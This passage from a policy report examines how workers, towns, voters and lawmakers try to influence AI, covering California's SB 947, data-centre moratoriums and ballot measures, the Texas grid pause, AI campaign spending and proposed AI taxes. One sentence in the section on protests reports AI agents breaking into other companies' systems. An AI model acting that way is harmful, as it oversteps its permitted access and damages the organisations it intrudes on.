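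The act does not let her sue for a breach herself. California's labor commissioner can investigate, and public prosecutors can go to court and may seek punitive damages. The basic penalty is $500 per violation. If an hour of a manager's time costs $60, skipping an hour-long review saves money on average if the chance of a $500 penalty is below 12%. The commissioner's office is also overstretched. In 2024, the state auditor reported that the office had a backlog of 47,000 wage claims. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that workers will try to use a separate law that lets employees claim some penalties on the state's behalf, but the courts have yet to decide whether that law covers breaches of this act.

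The act helps workers by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But the worker first has to learn that software was involved, and the notice goes only to people whose employer admits relying primarily on it. GovBuddy's copy of the act, *SB 947* (2026), does not define "primarily". A manager who looks at the ranking, glances at a personnel file and says he made up his own mind might send no notice. The Uber drivers faced the same problem until a court looked at what the human reviewers had actually done.

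Lawmakers removed stronger protections from earlier versions of SB 947. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), those versions would have let workers sue for damages, covered the "deactivation" of app accounts, and given people a copy of up to 12 months of their data. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that covered contractors and applied to hiring and promotion as well as dismissal. That bill mostly required employers to give notice before using the software, and Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", as quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

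Since January 2026, drivers for some California app companies have had the right to form organisations and bargain (Satenberg, 2025, *California Legislative Update For Employers*). Drivers left out of the act could use this right to try to bargain for the protection against deactivation that the act no longer contains.

The act also doesn't stop an employer from replacing the packer with a robot. A companion law, SB 951, only makes such decisions easier to see. From January 2027, if automation was a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer must disclose this in the layoff notice and list the jobs and the type of technology involved, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 951 also requires some employers to report when technology leads them to stop hiring, according to The National Law Review's *California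 Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. A graduate could learn from those reports why her field has so few openings.

### Consultation where there is no union

Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most have nobody to negotiate over AI for them. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes requiring companies with 500 or more employees to consult their workers before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. Where there is no union, workers would elect at least five representatives without the employer's involvement. Before using the system, the company would have to explain what it is for, discuss it with them in good faith and give a written decision. Every worker, including contractors, could also request a review of the system's decisions by a human with the power to overrule them.

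In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the company then needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the two can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

| Arrangement | When workers hear about the system | Who speaks for them | Who decides if they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | After a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Each worker alone | The employer, after a human check |
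| Platform Work Directive | Before a platform introduces or substantially changes it | Workers' representatives | The platform, though workers can contest individual decisions |
| Commonplace's proposal | Before the company uses it | A union or elected representatives | The employer, in writing |
| German works council | Before the company introduces monitoring technology | The elected council | A conciliation committee |

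Consultation without a veto can still give workers some bargaining power, because delay costs the company money. If a new system would save a company $1 million a month and worker representatives could insist on two months of proper discussion, the company could gain up to $2 million by getting them to agree sooner. The representatives might win retraining or a slower schedule in return. They would not save many jobs this way if the company expected the savings to continue for years.

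Commonplace suggests that large companies could start voluntarily and together, so that none would fall behind. That seems optimistic, since each company would gain by using AI while the others were still consulting. Its other proposal, a legal minimum for everyone, deals with that better. Workers would also need the time and expertise to question a complicated system. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) calls for money and organisers for worker and community groups, which might supply some of that expertise.

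A more pessimistic view is that office workers will lose their jobs before they organise. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali describes an experienced software engineer who now mostly supervises AI coding agents and seems proud of the change. Natali argues that such people rarely see themselves as "labour" until someone has replaced them, and that they should own a share of the machines instead. Hollywood writers are a partial counterexample, because they are also professionals and won terms on AI while they still had work. But they did so through a guild that dates from the 1930s, while programmers would have to build one now.

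### When a strike no longer hurts

Union rights depend on the threat of a strike, which automation can weaken. Suppose a full strike costs a port operator $10 million a day, and the union's demands would cost it $300 million. After 30 days, refusing has cost more than agreeing. If the union can afford to strike for 60 days, the operator has good reason to settle. But if machines can keep 80% of the cargo moving, the strike costs only $2 million a day. The operator could then hold out for 150 days, and the union would run out of money first.

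A pay rise does nothing to prevent this, and may speed it up by making machines look cheaper. Staffing rules like those of the East Coast dockworkers help because they keep people necessary to the port's operation while the contract lasts. Such rules are closer to preserving implicit influence than to selling it. The employer can still try to buy out the rules or let them expire at the next negotiation, and shippers have a reason to move cargo to ports without them.

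Rights to notice and arbitration may survive on paper after the union has lost the ability to strike, but they have a different weakness, which is that someone has to watch for breaches and pay for the cases. If studios gave half of all roles to synthetic performers, the actors' union would have more cases to bring but fewer members paying dues to fund them. The *Fortnite* charge and the dispute over the gate in Mobile both began because a union with staff and money noticed what the employer had done.

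Rights in public law can outlast a company's need for workers. A dismissed driver can ask for her data even if Uber no longer needs any drivers. But she needs a court, a data protection authority or a labour inspectorate to make the company answer. Voters and legislators decide how much money and power those bodies have, and they left most of Europe's platform workers without the new protections on 2 December.

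## How residents, voters and legislatures have tried to steer AI

A union loses leverage when an employer can manage without its members. But AI companies still need land, water and electricity, and to get them they need permission from the places where they build. A large data centre, which houses the computers that run AI, typically needs zoning approval, a connection to the power grid and a permit for its backup generators. Elected officials control or oversee many of these approvals, so nearby residents can have a say in the project even if no employer needs their labour.

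### Why a town can say no

How much say residents have over a new data centre depends on the local zoning code, which lists what owners may build on each piece of land. If the code permits a use "by right", staff approve any plan that meets the rules. If it doesn't, the developer has to ask for an exception or a change to the code, which usually means a public hearing and a vote. Aurora, Illinois, had no category for data centres and treated them like warehouses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). For years, staff there approved them without a public hearing.

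In Peculiar, Missouri, a town of about 5,600 people, residents stopped a $1.5 billion data centre called Project Harper. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public challenges to AI, reports that a woman in Chesterton, Indiana, who had successfully opposed a similar project, helped them by sharing her campaign materials. In October 2024, Peculiar's Board of Aldermen removed data centres from the uses its code allowed, which effectively ended the project.

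In October 2026 the city council of San Jose, California, voted 8–0 to reject an appeal led by labour groups against a data centre, which city staff had approved, inside a building that the chip company Nvidia uses, according to San Jose Inside's *San Jose, Santa Clara Avoid Moves Taken by Other CA Cities*. The appeal challenged only that approval, whereas Peculiar's residents had persuaded their officials to change the rule. The council was drafting new standards for large data centres at the time and had already decided against a temporary ban.

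Residents sometimes oppose a project on land that their local government doesn't control. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data centre from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply there, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). In November, state regulators gave SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion project that appears to be the same one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Local activists had protested that it would use up water and raise energy bills.

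### How much building have residents stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch (2026), a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers. It counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. For the next three months it counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its free summary counts blocked and delayed projects together.

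The research firm SemiAnalysis checked thousands of projects against more than 300 local moratoriums and reached a very different result. According to Tom's Hardware, the firm found about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, were likely to open late. Those three projects account for 11% of the planned capacity in those areas and 6% of the 38 GW that the firm expects to come online nationwide in 2027.

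Most moratoriums only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect a project that already has its permits. Others expire before a developer needs approval, or cover places where nobody planned to build. Michigan has 45 moratoriums and almost no planned capacity in the areas they cover. A Pennsylvania township did delay a project by adopting its moratorium before the developer, NorthPoint, had filed its application. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project and now expects to wait until next year for local approval.

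Both sets of figures can be right. A developer who applies in three towns and builds in the only one that agrees would add two blocked projects to Data Center Watch's count without building any less. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore a better guide to how fast AI capacity is growing, while the Data Center Watch figure is a better guide to how often residents succeed in opposing projects. However, SemiAnalysis left out one of the pauses in Texas, and including it could raise its total.

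Developers and state politicians have also pressured local governments into dropping data center bans. Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026). Nearby Hood County rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no authority to impose a ban, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

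### The Texas pause

The Texas state government had the authority that its counties lacked. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data centre trying to join the power grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres that use 75 megawatts or more (a small city needs about 100 megawatts at its peak). Developers had to disclose their expected use of power and water, their tax incentives, their plans to limit noise and the names of their owners, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

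The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had started approving connections again. A developer with a permit could therefore build a data centre but not power it from the grid. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December.

News reports that Texas had frozen 1,800 data centres exaggerated the effect. The 1,800 were requests to join the grid, totalling more than 474 GW, which is over five times the most power Texas has ever used at once. The chairman of the Public Utility Commission said in June that much of this demand "will not actually come here". In September, ERCOT put 204 projects, totalling 66 GW, in its top tier and excluded 373 others, totalling 302 GW, from its first round of studies.

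Texans had no vote on the pause, which one official could start and end. But Abbott was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, who often attacked his record on data centres and promised an immediate moratorium until legislators wrote stricter rules. Electoral pressure may well have led Abbott, who had welcomed the industry, to restrain it. Hinojosa still won, and takes office in January.

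The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract under which data centres and other large users would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. This measure is less dramatic but might do more for household bills. Anyone can comment on it until 14 December, but lawyers and power companies are much more likely to do so than the people whose bills it would affect.

### What a veto costs

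The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that a national moratorium on AI data centres would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and cost local governments billions in tax revenue (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The jobs claim mostly concerns construction, since data centres need few permanent staff. The tax claim is stronger. For example, a town of 5,000 households that refused a data centre paying $10 million a year in local tax would forgo $2,000 per household each year.

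Refusing a data centre may just move it elsewhere. California has high electricity prices and long waits for grid connections, and neighbouring states now serve almost all new Californian demand, according to a property analyst in Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* (2026). This example involves prices and delays rather than a ban, but a ban would presumably also push developers to other states. Archie Hall of The Economist, cited by Tom's Hardware, guesses that moratoriums will affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them.

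If residents reject a data centre and it moves to the next county on the same grid, they avoid the noise and traffic but may still pay more for electricity, while their neighbours get the tax revenue. The operator of the grid that serves Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and other states expects demand to rise about 40% by 2035, largely because of data centres. No single town on that grid can protect its residents from the effect on prices.

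Local limits on new data centres can also help the companies that voters want to restrain. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that when new centres are harder to build, existing ones face less competition and may command higher rents.

These are good reasons to doubt that vetoes will slow AI much, but they don't show that residents are wrong to use them. People may reasonably value quiet or a reliable well more than tax revenue. A veto also gives a town something to bargain with. National Law Review advises developers to offer communities benefits early to avoid a ballot challenge.

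### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose stricter rules in 40 of them. Other trackers count up to 45 measures. About half of the measures were in Ohio. More than half began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centres | 76% in favour |
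| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban data centres | 77% in favour |
| A community in Kansas | Ban, for ten years, those that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed; only another public vote can reverse it |
| Several places, mainly in the Midwest | Limit electricity use, typically to 25 MW | Passed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects | Failed |

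Towns, cities and counties in ten states voted on data centres, and many chose limits that would still allow a small one. No state voted as a whole, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which describes the Kansas measure, says that all ten voted for bans. State law will often protect projects that already have approval.

The votes are also weak evidence of what people think about AI itself. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) grouped roughly 240 Reddit posts that opposed data centres. About a third were about contested approvals, secrecy and distrust of officials, and only 13% were about political opposition, such as calls for a national pause. Reddit users aren't typical voters, but the result is consistent with the measures, which mostly regulate electricity and land.

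Money seems to have had little effect on these local votes. Mother Jones quotes a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a motive to overstate the gap, but the results would be striking even if it were much smaller.

### What AI money bought

Two political networks with AI industry funding spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, got much of its funding from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight, and half of its donations came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). AI companies and their investors therefore helped fund both sides of the choice voters had about AI policy.

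NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that its money was more effective. In the contest where the two networks fought hardest, Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Leading the Future also spent over $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

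Winning candidates did not always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Similarly, on the other side, Public First spent over $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee win her primary in March, and in August she co-sponsored a tax on AI companies.

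Some winning candidates in the US midterms had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45%. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University cautioned against reading too much into the link between opposing data centres and winning, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI still came last in polls that ranked it against other issues.

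Campaign money is more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill, and the president can veto any that passes Congress. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but they will still need Republican votes and Trump's signature to regulate AI.

### Bills that would reach beyond the building site

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction and expansion of AI data centres across the United States. It would cover any data centre above 20 MW. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that the moratorium would last until Congress required government review of AI products before release, limited job losses, shared AI's economic benefits more widely, kept data centres from raising electricity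 prices, and gave communities the right to refuse them.

Only the last two conditions are about data centres. The bill would use the government's undoubted power over construction to try to force Congress to decide matters that no town can vote on, namely what AI companies may release and who gains from it. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, so the pressure on them would build slowly.

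Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March. Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with a warning that it would amount to surrendering to China. By June the House version had nine co-sponsors, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles energy and technology, had called for a national moratorium. On 17 November, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Neither house has passed it. It will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

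Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats, called for taxes on AI in separate articles in May. Warren wanted the revenue to fund health care, education and unemployment insurance, while Casar wanted it to fund a jobs programme, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. In August, Casar, Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House.

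A bill introduced by Rep. Greg Casar would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company that sold $1 million of tokens as part of a $3 million AI service would pay tax on $3 million, so it could not avoid the tax by setting a low price on its tokens. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would go to a new agency that created jobs in building, child care and elder care.

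For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the bill would tax a company only if it used one to reduce workforce costs. The company could claim that it had only wanted to improve its service, much as a Californian manager can claim that he didn't rely primarily on software when he fired someone.

Congress has not passed this bill either. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* lists it among several proposals, including one from Senator Mark Kelly for a 50% tax on AI companies' excess profits. Sanders has gone further, proposing a public fund that would own a stake in the largest AI companies. He estimates it would be worth about $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year at first. Those payments would equal about 5% of the fund's value each year, which is plausible if the companies keep their value.

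### Who has a seat when companies set the pace

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

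People who want AI to slow down have mostly had to protest from outside. More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February, and hundreds marched from near the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November, according to News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The February marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Some of those executives called for slower development in September, but only after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The break-ins probably influenced them more than the march did.

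Employees have been more effective than marchers. In 2018, over 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. In 2026, OpenAI's staff objected strongly to Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

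| | Who took part | Was it binding? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google petition, 2018 | Over 4,000 employees | No | Google gave up the contract, but dropped its promise on weapons in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff objections, 2026 | Employees | No | Brockman withheld $25 million |
| White House accord, 2026 | The president and six companies | No | Companies made promises about controls and audits |
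| London march, November 2026 | Anyone who came | No | No known change in policy |

The employees fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because their employers needed them and knew they could leave. Their leverage would shrink if AI systems took over AI research. They were also a small, well-paid group, whose views on AI may differ from those of a truck driver who expects to lose his job to it.

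### When a company asks the public

AI companies have occasionally invited members of the public to help make a decision. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the ideas on the list overlapped with those on Anthropic's own list. In tests, the experimental model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias.

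Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the list it used for its Claude 3 models in March 2024. So the public changed a real product, but only slightly. Anthropic had chosen the question and decided which answers to use. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should build more powerful models or how fast. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document of its own.

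Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that helped organise the February march, wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be legally binding. Campaigners on climate and the economy have made similar demands with little success, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* points out. Ireland's assembly on abortion is an encouraging exception. In 2017 it recommended changing the constitution. It had no power to change the law itself, but the government held a referendum the next year, and about two-thirds of voters backed the change.

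### Why sites are easier to influence than AI

People have so far had much more influence over where data centres go than over what AI companies build, who owns them or how fast AI spreads. Local governments have the legal power to control land use, and a town can use it without persuading anyone else. To make AI companies submit to safety reviews, voters need a majority in the House, 60 senators and a president who agrees. A tax on those companies would also need the House and the president, but special rules for budget bills could let it pass the Senate with a simple majority.

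People can also use AI far from the data centre that runs it. Peculiar's residents kept a data centre out of their town, but a bookkeeper there could still lose her job to a model running in Virginia, and neither local zoning nor lower electricity bills would prevent that.

Enough local refusals could slow AI too, because companies need somewhere to put their computers, but that would take years. Of the 38 GW of data center capacity due in 2027, 22 GW is already under construction, and most of the remaining 16 GW has financing. New bans would mainly affect later projects, and developers could use that time to look for places that will accept them or to lobby state and federal governments to overrule the towns.
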